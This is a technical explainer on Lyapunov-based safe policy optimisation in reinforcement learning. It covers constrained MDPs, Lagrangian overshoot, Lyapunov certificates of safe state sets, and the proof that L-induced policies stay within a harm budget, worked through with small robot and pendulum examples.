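# Lyapunov-based safe policy optimisation and the cost of its linear programs

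## What does it mean for a learning agent to stay within a safety budget?

Lyapunov-based safe policy optimisation is a family of reinforcement learning methods for agents that must keep some harm below a fixed limit while they are still learning. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, observes what follows, and adjusts its behaviour to lower a running cost or, equivalently, raise a running reward. Ordinary algorithms let the agent try anything while it learns. That is harmless in a video game, but a bad trial on a physical robot can wreck the hardware or hurt somebody nearby. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) developed the method for problems with a finite number of actions. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) extended it to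 robots and other systems whose actions are continuous quantities.

### States, policies and expected totals

The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states x, a set of actions a, a start state x0, a task cost c(x, a) incurred at each step, and transition probabilities P(x'|x, a), the chance of landing in state x' after taking action a in state x. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The agent chooses actions using a policy π, which gives the probability π(a|x) of taking action a in state x, and it learns by changing π.

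For example, a delivery robot might start at a dock and go either through a busy hall or around through an empty corridor. It picks the hall with probability p. The robot tries to minimise delivery time in minutes, and harm is measured by how many times it bumps into people.

| State | Minutes | Bumps | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock (start) | 1 | 0 | hall with probability p, otherwise corridor |
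| Corridor | 7 | 0 | delivery done |
| Hall | 2 | 1 | done with probability 1/2, otherwise crowd |
| Crowd | 2 | 2 | delivery done |

If p = 1/2, we can find the expected number of bumps per delivery by working backwards. It is 2 from the crowd, 1 + 1/2 · 2 = 2 from the hall, and 0 from the corridor, so from the dock it is 0 + 1/2 · 2 + 1/2 · 0 = 1. Each of these numbers is the value of its state, which is the expected total from that state to the end of the run. The value function is the full list of these values. We write D_π(x) for the expected total harm from state x under policy π, and C_π(x) for the expected total task cost. The same calculation gives C_π = 6 minutes at the dock.

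The rule behind each step is the Bellman equation: the value of a state equals the cost paid there plus the average value of the next state. Chow and colleagues write it with an operator, which takes any function V on the states and any per-step cost h and returns a new function:

T_{π,h}[V](x) = Σ_a π(a|x) [ h(x, a) + Σ_{x'} P(x'|x, a) V(x') ]

With d for the per-step harm, the Bellman equation becomes T_{π,d}[D_π] = D_π, and D_π is zero once the run has ended. So D_π is the only function that the operator leaves unchanged, and applying the operator repeatedly to a wrong guess converges to it. If the initial guess is zero bumps everywhere, the value at the dock is 0, then 1/2, then 1, where it stays, because the crowd is two moves from the dock and each application carries harm back by one move.

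The 2018 paper assumes that every run ends within a fixed number of steps, which keeps these totals finite. The 2019 paper lets runs go on forever and multiplies a cost t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below one. The operator then has a γ in front of its second sum.

### A budget for harm

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an MDP with two additions, a constraint cost d(x) ≥ 0 for each state and a budget d0. The problem is now to

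minimise C_π(x0) over all policies π, subject to D_π(x0) ≤ d0.

This literature uses "feasible" and "safe" interchangeably for a policy that meets the inequality. Chow and colleagues consider it more natural to define safety over a whole trajectory than over particular states and actions, as one would by adding a penalty to the task cost of each dangerous step.

Suppose the robot has a budget of one bump per delivery on average. Always taking the hall means 4 minutes and 2 bumps per delivery, while always taking the corridor means 8 minutes and no bumps. The best policy within the budget is to choose the route by tossing a fair coin at the dock, which averages 6 minutes and one bump. No deterministic policy does as well, whereas in a finite MDP without a budget some deterministic policy is always optimal.

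The coin toss is the solution of a small linear program. A linear program asks for the values of some unknowns that minimise a weighted sum of them, under conditions that are themselves weighted sums:

minimise 4 p_hall + 8 p_corridor

subject to p_hall + p_corridor = 1, 2 p_hall ≤ 1, and neither probability negative.

The permitted values form a region with flat sides, and when the region is bounded, at least one of its corners attains the minimum. Solving the program means finding such a point or showing that no values meet all the conditions. Here the region is a line segment with corners at (0, 1), where the cost is 8, and (1/2, 1/2), where it is 6. Larger programs have too many corners to list, so the simplex algorithm moves from one corner to a better one, while interior-point methods move through the inside of the region. When a CMDP is small and its transition probabilities are known,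 a single larger linear program yields the optimal policy for every state at once.

### Averages and single runs

The inequality D_π(x0) ≤ d0 limits the average over all of a policy's possible runs. With the coin toss, half of the robot's deliveries cause no bumps, a quarter cause one, and a quarter cause three, which is three times the budget. The policy still counts as safe because the average is one bump. Limiting the average only weakly limits single runs. Since harm is never negative, Markov's inequality implies that at most a fraction 1/k of runs can reach k times the budget.

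The budget also applies only at the start state. Once the robot is in the hall, the expected future harm is 2, twice the budget, and the definition allows this.

How much this matters depends on the kind of harm. Limiting the average is about right for wear on a gearbox, which adds up over many runs, but not for collisions at speed. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) object that a car which keeps to its lane only "on average" can still cause a catastrophe, and they require the budget to hold in every run with probability one. That stricter rule keeps the robot out of the hall altogether and adds two minutes to the average delivery. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) compare seven formulations in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* and count the expected total among the most popular, because harm then has the same mathematical structure as reward.

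### The chance of ever entering a hazard

One kind of probability does fit the CMDP form exactly. Suppose that the agent may enter a set H of hazardous states with probability at most d0, say 0.05. Counting visits to H gives the wrong total, since one run can visit several times. In an appendix, Chow and colleagues attach a flag s to the state. It starts at 1 and drops to 0 on the step after the first visit to H:

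s' = s · 1{x ∉ H}, with constraint cost s · 1{x ∈ H}

Here 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. The agent's first entry into H adds 1 to the run's total, and later entries add nothing. The total is therefore 1 if the run ever touches H and 0 otherwise, so its average is the probability of touching H. Recording whether the agent has already entered H doubles the size of the state space.

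The flag must depend on the state the agent is leaving. One line of the appendix uses the state just entered instead, which would lower the flag before the charge was applied, so no run would ever incur one. The transition rule for the enlarged process, a few lines later, is correct.

Without the flag, a limit on expected visits still works as a cautious substitute for a limit on the probability of at least one visit, because the expected number is never smaller than that probability. If both the hall and the crowd count as hazardous, the robot makes 1.5p hazardous visits on average but makes at least one with probability p. A cap of 0.3 therefore permits p up to 0.2 without the flag and up to 0.3 with it.

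Discounting makes the visit count a weaker stand-in for the probability of entry, because later visits carry less weight. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the visit budget shrinks with the same discount, the probability of entry over a horizon T can exceed its target δ by at most δT(1 − γ)/(2γ^T). For T = 100 and γ = 0.99, this bound permits a true probability of up to about 2.4 times the target. The paper also reports a practical reason to prefer per-step costs. In its humanoid and drone control work, learning tended to stall when the cost registered only whether the whole run had been safe, possibly because such a cost is so sparse.

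### Safe at the end, or safe all along

A learning algorithm produces a sequence of policies π_0, π_1, π_2 and so on, and the agent usually has to run each one to gather data for the next. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, distinguish safety at convergence, which requires only the final policy to stay within the budget, from safety during training, which requires D_π(x0) ≤ d0 for every policy in the sequence. The difference hardly matters in a simulator, but on hardware the unsafe policies run during training do real damage.

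The most familiar approach to CMDPs, the Lagrangian method, aims at safety at convergence. It puts a price λ ≥ 0 on each unit of harm and looks for a balance point of

min over π, max over λ ≥ 0: C_π(x0) + λ (D_π(x0) − d0).

With λ fixed, this is an ordinary MDP with per-step cost c + λd, and any standard algorithm can handle it. If some policy stays strictly below the budget, there is a value of λ for which the constrained optimum is among the solutions. That value isn't known in advance, so the algorithm adjusts λ during training. After each policy update, it adds η(D_π(x0) − d0) to λ, where η is a step size, and sets λ to zero if the result is negative. This increases the weight on harm when the policy exceeds the budget and reduces it when the policy is under budget.

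In the robot example, let η = 0.8 and the starting price be zero. The hall route costs 4 + 2λ and the corridor costs 8, so the robot takes the hall as long as λ is below 2. At prices of 0, 0.8 and 1.6 it takes the hall and causes two bumps per delivery, twice its budget. At 2.4 it switches to the corridor and causes none. The price then falls back to 1.6, the robot returns to the hall, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. Over the long run the harm averages one bump per delivery, which meets the budget, but every other policy causes twice the allowed harm. A smaller η would narrow the swings in price but lengthen the opening run of unsafe policies. Practical algorithms change the policy gradually, which softens the cycle but does not by itself prevent the overshoot.

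Stooke and colleagues explain the overshoot in terms of control engineering. The Lagrange multiplier, which sets the penalty for violations, accumulates past violations. This makes it an integral controller, which lags behind the quantity it should regulate if badly tuned. The convergence proofs also require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, which adds to the delay, so the agent may go through many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect. Stooke and colleagues make the multiplier also respond to the current violation and its rate of change. On Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, this damped the oscillations and sharply reduced violations.

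Damping does not guarantee that the cost stays within the limit, however. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) compares a fixed Lagrange multiplier chosen by a sweep, the simple update rule above, and the rule of Stooke and colleagues. On four navigation tasks, each with cost limits of 10 and 25, the average cost over the last 5% of training, when the Lagrangian method should perform best, exceeded the limit in 11 of 24 cases. Several of these averages were less than one unit over. The worst was about 27 against a limit of 10. It came from the damped rule, which used a single set of gains on all tasks, so poor tuning may be part of the reason. To reduce the oscillations, *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a controller that estimates and cancels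 disturbances and includes both earlier update rules as special cases. Mestres and colleagues still write that the common methods, including constrained policy optimisation, generally do not guarantee that the constraint holds throughout learning.

Chow and colleagues designed the Lyapunov method for safety during training. Given a feasible policy, the algorithm should compute a better one that is also feasible before the agent runs it. This is difficult because the budget is a single inequality about whole runs, while an algorithm sets a policy state by state. More trips through the hall mean more meetings with the crowd, so a change at one state that seems to stay within the budget may exceed it when combined with changes elsewhere.

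A crude remedy is to divide the budget d0 evenly over time and require, at every state, that the expected harm at the next step be at most d0/T̄, where T̄ is the greatest possible length of a run. Any policy that meets this condition everywhere is feasible, but Chow and colleagues point out that the condition can be much stricter than the budget. For the robot, T̄ is 3, so the limit per step is a third of a bump. In the hall, the next step brings one bump on average under any policy, so no policy meets the condition, including the one that always takes the corridor.

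## How does a Lyapunov function certify a safe set of states?

Control engineers use Lyapunov functions to turn a condition on single steps into a guarantee about whole trajectories. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov devised the method to show that a system of differential equations settles at an equilibrium, without solving the equations. A Lyapunov function is a function V of the state that is zero at a target state, positive everywhere else, and falls with every step the system takes. Energy often works as V. For example, a ball rolling across a flat floor loses kinetic energy to friction, so it must come to rest, and we know this without calculating where or when.

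### Why a trajectory cannot leave a level set

Suppose a system's state is a single number x, its target is zero, and each step moves x to x' = ½x(1 + x). Let V(x) = x². Each step multiplies x by (1 + x)/2, which lies strictly between −1 and 1 when −3 < x < 1. V therefore falls from every state in that interval except the target, where it stays at zero.

| Start | After 1 step | After 2 | After 3 | In the long run |
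|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.50 | converges to 0 |
| −1.5 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.16 | converges to 0 |
| −2.5 | 1.88 | 2.70 | 4.98 | grows without limit |

A fall in V at the current state is not enough. From −2.5, the first step lowers V from 6.25 to about 3.5 but moves the system to about 1.88, where V rises, and the system never comes back.

A level set {x : V(x) ≤ k} rules this out if V falls everywhere in it except at the target. With k = 0.81, the level set runs from −0.9 to 0.9. If V is at most 0.81 now, it will be at most 0.81 after the next step, so the system stays in the level set. The same argument applies to every later step. Control theorists call such a set forward invariant.

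If V and the rule of motion are continuous, the system also converges to the target. V keeps falling but cannot go below zero, so it approaches some limit m. If m were positive, the state would stay forever in the part of the level set where V ≥ m. Every step from there lowers V by at least some fixed amount, so V would eventually drop below m, a contradiction.

The region of attraction is the set of states from which the system converges to the target. In this example it is the interval −2 < x < 1, because one step from anywhere in it lands between −1/8 and 1. The level sets of V = x² are symmetric around zero, so they can certify only −1 < x < 1. The state −1.5, for example, is safe, but this V cannot certify it. A certified set is in general an inner approximation of the true region, and a different V may give a larger one.

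*Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) gives a way to choose k. For a region X where V falls, k can be any positive number below the smallest value of V among the states outside X that the system might reach from X in one step. Here X is −3 < x < 1, and one step from X can reach anything up to 3. The smallest value of V between 1 and 3 is 1, so k can be any positive number below 1.

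### Giving the agent only downhill actions

A learning agent keeps changing its policy, which changes the rule of motion. Perkins and Barto (2002), in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by having the designer choose V by hand and give the agent only actions that lower it. V therefore falls even when the agent is learning, exploring or acting at random.

Suppose V is positive outside a target set T, and every available action either brings the system into T or lowers V by at least Δ. Starting from a state x, the system then reaches T within V(x)/Δ steps, rounded up, because otherwise V would fall to zero or below outside T. Until then, the system stays in the set of states where V is at most V(x).

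Noise can make guaranteed descent unrealistic, so Perkins and Barto also proved a weaker result. It assumes that V has an upper bound M outside T and that, at each step, the agent has probability at least q of choosing an action that makes the required progress with probability at least p. If n is M/Δ rounded up, n successes in a row are enough to reach T, and each block of n steps has at least a (pq)^n chance of producing them. The system therefore reaches T eventually with probability one. The bound can be very loose. With pq = 0.1 and n = 5, it guarantees only a 1 in 100,000 chance per block. Since V may rise between successes, the system is also no longer guaranteed to stay in its starting level set.

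They tested the idea on a simulated pendulum whose motor is too weak to lift it directly, so the agent has to swing it back and forth to build up energy. An upright pendulum at rest has a mechanical energy of 2 in their units, and they set V to 2 minus the current energy. Torque in the direction of motion adds energy. Once the energy reaches 2, the controller cuts the torque and the pendulum coasts upright.

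The safest agent could only switch between two control laws, one stronger than the other, that both raise the pendulum's energy. Perkins and Barto compared it with agents that had less restricted sets of actions. They trained each agent for 20,000 trials in 25 independent runs. The local controller in the last row of the table holds the pendulum upright once it is nearly there.

| Available actions | First 10 test trials reaching the goal | Mean time, first 10 tests | Mean time, last 1,000 tests |
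|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-raising laws only | 100% | 25.4 s | 21.0 s |
| Energy-raising laws and constant torques | 96.0% | 70.7 s | 19.8 s |
| Constant torques only | 82.4% | 222 s | 19.5 s |
| Constant torques and a local controller | 50.4% | 584 s | 18.7 s |

The restricted agent never took longer than 35.2 seconds in a test, while each of the other agents reached the 900-step limit in some tests. The second row shows that including good actions in the menu was not enough to prevent these timeouts.

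The restriction also adds about 1.2 seconds to each swing-up, based on the first two rows. Energy rises at a rate equal to velocity times torque, so it rises slowly near a turning point. A faster policy pushes against the motion to turn the pendulum around sooner, but this briefly lowers the energy, so the restricted agent is not allowed to do it. The last row overstates the delay because the agent in that row could also apply torque during the final upswing.

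In another experiment, random disturbances acted on the pendulum throughout each 999-second trial, and the agent had to keep it near upright for as long as possible. These disturbances alone ensure that the pendulum reaches the upright region with probability one under any controller, so that guarantee is little help in judging how good a controller is. Over the first ten tests, an agent using control laws designed to return the pendulum upright spent an average of 287 seconds away from upright, compared with 925 seconds for an agent using constant torques.

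### Certifying a region while learning the dynamics

To restrict actions in this way, a designer must already know which ones lower V. *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues, 2016) replaced some of this knowledge with measurements, estimating a fixed controller's region of attraction from experiments that never left the region. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) extended the approach to a policy that changes as it learns.

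The system is deterministic, with x' = f(x, a). The designer supplies an approximate model of f, and a Gaussian process learns the model's errors from noisy measurements. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that returns a prediction μ(x, a) and an uncertainty σ(x, a), which is small near the data and grows away from it. The central assumption is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true next state lies within βσ(x, a) of the prediction for all states and actions at every stage of learning. The number β sets how cautious the bounds are.

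Berkenkamp and colleagues also assume that f, V and the policy are Lipschitz continuous: a small change in the input changes the output by at most a constant multiple of it. Call these constants K_f, K_V and K_π. The value of V at the next state is then at most

U(x, a) = V(μ(x, a)) + K_V β σ(x, a).

If U(x, π(x)) < V(x) throughout a level set, the level set is safe. No computer can check infinitely many states one by one, so the algorithm checks a grid on which every state is within distance τ of a grid point. To cover the states in between, it demands a margin at each grid point:

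U(x, π(x)) < V(x) − Kτ, where K = K_V K_f (K_π + 1) + K_V.

The margin follows from the Lipschitz constants. Moving a distance τ from a grid point changes V by at most K_V τ. It also changes the policy's action by at most K_π τ, so the next state moves by at most K_f (K_π + 1)τ. V at the next state therefore changes by at most K_V K_f (K_π + 1)τ.

We can try this on the earlier system, between −0.9 and 0.9. The rule of motion is known and already includes the policy, so there is no statistical error. The constants are K_V = 1.8 for V and 1.4 for the rule. With grid points 0.01 apart, τ is 0.005 and the margin is 1.8 × (1.4 + 1) × 0.005, or about 0.022. At x = 0.9, V falls by 0.079, so the check succeeds. But at x = 0.1, V is only 0.01, so it cannot fall by 0.022 and the check fails.

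The check fails at every grid point within 0.16 of the target and succeeds from 0.19 outwards. States near the target where the check fails cannot leave the interval in one step, so the system still stays between −0.9 and 0.9, but the check no longer proves that it converges to zero. A finer grid shrinks the region where the check fails but does not eliminate it. Berkenkamp and colleagues rely on an initial policy that already stabilises the system in a small region around the target, and they count the condition as met there.

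Each round of the practical algorithm has five steps:

1. Adjust the policy by gradient descent to lower the predicted task cost, with a penalty where U is too large.
2. Find the largest level set {x : V(x) ≤ k} in which every grid point passes the check.
3. Within that level set, find the state-action pairs for which U(x, a) ≤ k, so that the next state is also in the set.
4. Steer the system to the pair with the widest confidence interval, using the current policy as a backup, and measure what happens.
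5. Update the Gaussian process.

An exploratory action may raise V as long as the next state is inside the certified level set. Perkins and Barto's strictest agent could not take such actions. If a policy update shrinks the set, the algorithm can return to the previous policy.

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove more for an idealised version of the algorithm, which finds the policy with the largest certifiable level set. Finding that policy is intractable in general. They assume that the model errors are sufficiently smooth and that β grows by a specified formula. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every certified set lies inside the true region of attraction and no exploratory step leaves that region. After finitely many measurements, the algorithm has also explored at least as much as an oracle that knows the outcome of each safe action up to a chosen accuracy. The safety argument still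 holds for the practical version, but the exploration guarantee does not.

The theory takes V as given, and the experiments use the task's value function. If each step outside the target has cost r > 0 and there is no discounting, then V(x) = r + V(x'), so V falls by r at each step. The paper prints the inequality between V(x) and V(x') the wrong way round. With a discount factor γ, V(x') = (V(x) − r)/γ, which is below V(x) only if r > (1 − γ)V(x). The experiments use discounted costs, so the decrease still needs to be checked.

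The algorithm was tested on a simulated pendulum that starts near upright. Its torque is limited, so it falls if it tilts too far. The initial model was linear, ignored friction and used too small a mass. The policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown well beyond the initial one while remaining inside the true region of attraction. Control had also improved markedly, and the pendulum never fell.

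The safety guarantee in that run was weaker than the theorem's. The theoretical bounds were too conservative for efficient learning, so Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed β at 2. They acknowledge that this makes the decrease in the Lyapunov function likely at each state separately, but not jointly across all states. Certifying a level set requires the decrease at every state in it, since the system can escape through a single state where the decrease fails.

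Grids also become impractically large as the number of state variables grows. With 100 points per variable, a pendulum, which has two variables, needs 10,000 grid points, while a system with 13 variables needs 10^26.

### Functions learned by neural networks

V can also be a neural network trained to meet the Lyapunov conditions. The training loss penalises V if it is negative or rises along the motion at any sampled state, or if it is nonzero at the target. But *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) points out that a low loss on the samples does not establish that the conditions hold between them. A survey, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), also warns that learned certificate functions may not have the properties they are meant to certify.

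When the equations of motion are available, a solver can check whether a learned function satisfies the Lyapunov conditions. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) credits Chang and colleagues with popularising a scheme that trains a network together with a controller while a solver searches for states that violate the conditions. If an exhaustive search finds none, the conditions hold throughout the region searched. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding* uses a quadratic form, V(x) = xᵀP(x)x, where a network supplies the matrix P. If P is positive definite by construction, V is positive everywhere away from the target, so one only needs to check that V decreases.

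Many reinforcement learning algorithms are model-free, so they have no equations to give a solver. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) reports that the field has moved decisively towards these methods since 2017, and that whether a certificate remains valid when a neural network approximates it is still an open problem.

In LAC, a model-free method by Han and colleagues, the critic also serves as the Lyapunov function, V. As Thorat describes it in *Safe Reinforcement Learning-Based Vibration Control* (2025), the critic outputs a vector and V is the sum of its squared entries, so V cannot be negative. Training moves V towards the current cost plus V at the next step, much as in training a value function. POLYC, which Chang and Gao introduced in *Stabilizing Neural Control Using Self-Learned Almost Lyapunov Critics* (2021),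 instead trains a separate Lyapunov network and uses it to guide Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard learning algorithm.

POLYC needs fresh data from the current policy, because whether V falls depends on what the policy does. Gill and Constantiescu (2025), in *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to reuse old data. Their network takes the action as an input too. For a stored step from x to x' under action a, taking time Δt, they compare V(x, a) with V(x', π(x')), where π(x') is the action the current policy would take next. The loss averages

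max(0, −V(x, a)) + max(0, [V(x', π(x')) − V(x, a)]/Δt + μ)

over the stored steps and adds the square of V at the target. The constant μ > 0 sets a minimum rate of decrease, and the policy incurs a penalty whenever V falls more slowly. Adding this penalty to Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), another standard algorithm, gives LSAC, and adding it to PPO gives LPPO.

Gill and Constantiescu tested LSAC on Pendulum-v1, a standard swing-up task, with 100,000 training steps and ten random seeds. It reached the highest reward in the fewest steps, ahead of SAC, LAC, POLYC and PPO. LPPO learned to fly a simulated quadrotor along a set path, a task with 13 state variables and four controls. Over ten seeds, its best reward was similar to POLYC's and slightly above PPO's, and it learned faster than POLYC. The paper plots these rewards but gives no numerical scores. Neither method has been tested on a physical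 robot.

For the pendulum, the paper also marks the states on simulated trajectories where V did not decrease. LSAC had the fewest violations, while POLYC and LAC had many more, but the paper gives no counts or percentages. The quadrotor experiment does not include this check.

Gill and Constantiescu suggest two ways to obtain a certificate. The first is to wait for the training loss to reach zero, but they explain that it never can, because V cannot fall any further once the system is at the target. They therefore propose a second way, which is to train with μ and then check the loss without it. That loss can reach zero, but it is also zero if V is zero everywhere, so a zero loss alone does not prove stability.

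The other is a theorem on "almost Lyapunov" functions, which allows V to rise in small regions. The experiments do not verify its conditions, and Gill and Constantiescu say that their work "currently lacks theoretical support". The good trajectories were therefore only observed in particular simulations, and no level set has been certified.

### Safe states and safe policies

Every trajectory that starts inside a certified level set stays inside it. If all hazardous states lie outside the set, an agent that starts inside never enters one. But the certificate doesn't limit harm that builds up inside the set, as a harm budget would. For example, a pendulum can wear out its motor without ever leaving its certified region.

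Conversely, a policy can meet its budget without staying in any such set. With the fair coin toss, for example, the delivery robot's expected future harm rises from 1 at the dock to 2 if it enters the hall. If V is this expected harm, the robot leaves the level set {x : V(x) ≤ 1} on half of its deliveries. The policy is still within budget because V averages 1 after the first step.

The method of Chow and colleagues keeps the one-step inequality but applies it to averages over next states. Its function L bounds the expected future harm. It certifies a set of policies rather than a set of states. These are called the L-induced policies, and their expected total harm from the start state is within budget.

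## How does a Lyapunov function prove that a policy stays within budget?

In a CMDP, a Lyapunov function L gives each state an allowance for the harm still to come. Any harm at the current state is subtracted from that state's allowance, and the remainder must cover the average allowance of the next state. If a policy meets this condition at every state, and the starting state's allowance is no larger than the budget, the policy is feasible.

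### An example with one decision

An agent starts at S and chooses between two actions. "Short" leads to a hazard H, and "long" leads to a harmless but slow state G. The run ends after either one.

| State | Task cost c | Constraint cost d | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| S (start) | 1 | 0 | H with probability p, otherwise G |
| H | 1 | 1 | end |
| G | 5 | 0 | end |

The expected harm is p, and the expected task cost is 1 + p + 5(1 − p) = 6 − 4p. The budget d0 is 0.4. Raising p lowers the task cost, so the best feasible policy has p = 0.4 and a task cost of 4.4. The baseline policy π_B has p = 0.1 and a task cost of 5.6, and it leaves three quarters of the budget unused.

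In this example, it is easy to see that p may rise to 0.4. But when there are thousands of states, an algorithm needs a test it can apply to one state at a time.

### The conditions on L

Chow and colleagues start from a feasible baseline π_B. A function L ≥ 0 is a Lyapunov function for this baseline if it meets three conditions:

1. T_{π_B,d}[L](x) ≤ L(x) at every state x before the end of the run;
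2. L(x) = 0 once the run has ended;
3. L(x0) ≤ d0.

Because d depends only on the state, condition 1 is the same as

d(x) + Σ_a π_B(a|x) Σ_{x'} P(x'|x, a) L(x') ≤ L(x).

The left side is the harm at x plus the average allowance at the next state.

The baseline's own constraint value D_{π_B} is always such a function. It meets condition 1 with equality, by the Bellman equation. It is zero after the episode ends, and it is at most d0 at the start because the baseline is feasible.

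The L-induced policies are the policies π that satisfy the same inequality, T_{π,d}[L](x) ≤ L(x), at every non-terminal state x. Condition 1 ensures that the baseline is one of them, so an algorithm that searches this set for a lower-cost policy can always fall back on the baseline.

### How the choice of L limits the update

For the example, write L as the triple (L(S), L(H), L(G)). The condition at H is 1 ≤ L(H), and the condition at G is 0 ≤ L(G). The condition at S is

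p L(H) + (1 − p) L(G) ≤ L(S).

All four functions below are valid Lyapunov functions for the baseline with p = 0.1.

| L = (L(S), L(H), L(G)) | Condition at S | Largest p | Task cost at that p |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 1, 0) | p ≤ 0.1 | 0.1 | 5.6 |
| (0.4, 1, 0) | p ≤ 0.4 | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| (0.4, 2, 0) | 2p ≤ 0.4 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| (0.4, 1, 0.1) | p + 0.1(1 − p) ≤ 0.4 | 1/3 | 4.67 |

The function (0.1, 1, 0) is the baseline's own constraint value, and it allows no improvement on the baseline. The policy with p = 0.3 fails this function's test even though its expected harm of 0.3 is within the budget. Passing the test is therefore sufficient for safety but not necessary. With (0.4, 1, 0), the condition at S is the same as the budget constraint, so every feasible policy passes.

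Raising L(S) loosens the condition at S because L(S) is on the right side, but raising L(H) or L(G) tightens that condition because they are on the left. The most useful L is therefore large where the agent has a decision to make and no larger than necessary at the states that follow. Chow and colleagues build L by adding an auxiliary cost to the baseline's harm, so choosing L is itself an optimisation problem.

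In this example, (0.4, 1, 0) is also the constraint value of the optimal policy. Kushwaha and Biron write the Lyapunov inequality with the optimal policy instead of the baseline. Their version describes the goal, an L whose test the optimal policy passes. An algorithm can check the baseline version in advance but not theirs, because it doesn't yet know the optimal policy.

### The proof

Let π be any L-induced policy, and write T for T_{π,d}. The proof uses the monotonicity of T, meaning that if V(x) ≤ W(x) at every state, then T[V](x) ≤ T[W](x) at every state. This holds because T averages V and W with the same non-negative weights and adds the same harm to both.

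1. Since π is L-induced, T[L] ≤ L at every state.
2. Apply T to both sides. Monotonicity gives T²[L] ≤ T[L], and T[L] ≤ L by step 1, so T²[L] ≤ L.
3. Repeating this gives T^k[L] ≤ L for every k.
4. Written out, T^k[L](x) is the expected harm over the first k steps from x, plus the expected allowance at the state the agent has then reached: T^k[L](x) = E[ Σ_{t<k} d(x_t) + L(x_k) ].
5. Let k be T̄, the greatest possible length of a run. By then the run is over, so L(x_k) = 0 and the sum contains all the harm in the run. Hence T^k[L](x) = D_π(x).
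6. Therefore D_π(x) ≤ L(x) at every state. At the start state, D_π(x0) ≤ L(x0) ≤ d0, so π is feasible.

With L = (0.4, 2, 0) and p = 0.2, one application of T gives 0.2 · 2 = 0.4 at S and lowers the value at H from 2 to 1. A second application gives 0.2 · 1 = 0.2 at S, which is the policy's true expected harm.

The same argument applied to the baseline shows why the baseline must be feasible. Any L that meets conditions 1 and 2 satisfies L(x0) ≥ D_{π_B}(x0). If the baseline exceeded the budget, L(x0) would exceed it too, so L could not meet condition 3.

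Chow and colleagues justify the result by noting that T is a contraction, which means it brings any two functions closer together. This explains why repeated applications converge to D_π, but the inequalities come from monotonicity. In their appendix, they apply the inequality until the run ends, so the number of applications varies from run to run. Using T̄ keeps that number fixed and changes nothing else, because steps after the end add no harm.

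L is never negative, so dropping L(x_k) from step 4 shows that the expected harm over the first k steps is at most L(x), however large k is. The proof therefore needs neither discounting nor a limit on the length of a run. With discounting, the last term in step 4 becomes γ^k L(x_k), which shrinks to zero as k grows if L is bounded.

One-step bounds like this predate their use in safe reinforcement learning. Glynn and Zeevi, in *Bounding Stationary Expectations of Markov Processes*, use a "mean drift" inequality to bound the long-run average of a quantity in a random process. A lemma in *CENTRY* (2026), a paper on estimating and monitoring AI risk, applies the idea to waiting times. If a function V ≥ 0 falls by at least c on average at each step outside a target set, the expected time to reach the target is at most the expected starting value of V divided by c. This is the harm bound with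 each step before the target counted as c units of "harm". It is also Perkins and Barto's limit of V(x)/Δ steps, stated for averages.

### From one budget to one condition per state

In the example, the agent makes a single decision and the budget is already a linear condition on p. With two decisions, the condition is no longer linear. Suppose H itself is harmless, but from H the agent moves to a crash with probability q, and otherwise the run ends. A crash causes one unit of harm, so the expected harm is pq.

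Let the baseline be p = q = 0.5, with a harm of 0.25. Raising either p or q alone to 0.8 brings the harm to 0.4, which is within the budget. Raising both to 0.8 brings it to 0.64. An algorithm that checked each change using the old value of the other probability would approve both and exceed the budget.

A Lyapunov function prevents this by fixing the allowance at H before the algorithm changes anything. Let L be 0.4 at S and 1 at the crash. The conditions are then q ≤ L(H) at H and p L(H) ≤ 0.4 at S. If L(H) = 0.5, p can rise to 0.8 but q cannot exceed 0.5. If L(H) = 0.8, q can rise to 0.8 but p cannot exceed 0.5. In both cases, the most harmful permitted combination of p and q has an expected harm of 0.4.

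In general, once L is fixed, the expected allowance after each action is a known number. The condition at state x is

Σ_a π(a|x) [ Σ_{x'} P(x'|x, a) L(x') ] ≤ L(x) − d(x).

This weighted sum uses only the action probabilities at x, so the algorithm can choose the probabilities at each state separately. Step 6 of the proof guarantees that the combined policy is feasible. Chow and colleagues describe this as guaranteeing global safety through "a set of local linear constraints".

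Treating the states separately also rules out some safe policies. If two policies are L-induced, then so is any policy that copies one of them at some states and the other elsewhere. Suppose the baseline in the two-decision problem has p = 0.4 and q = 1. The policy with p = 1 and q = 0.4 is equally safe. But if both were L-induced for the same L, the policy with p = q = 1 would be too. That policy crashes on every run, so the proof rules out any such L. An algorithm starting from this baseline therefore cannot reach the other policy in a single update, whichever L it uses.

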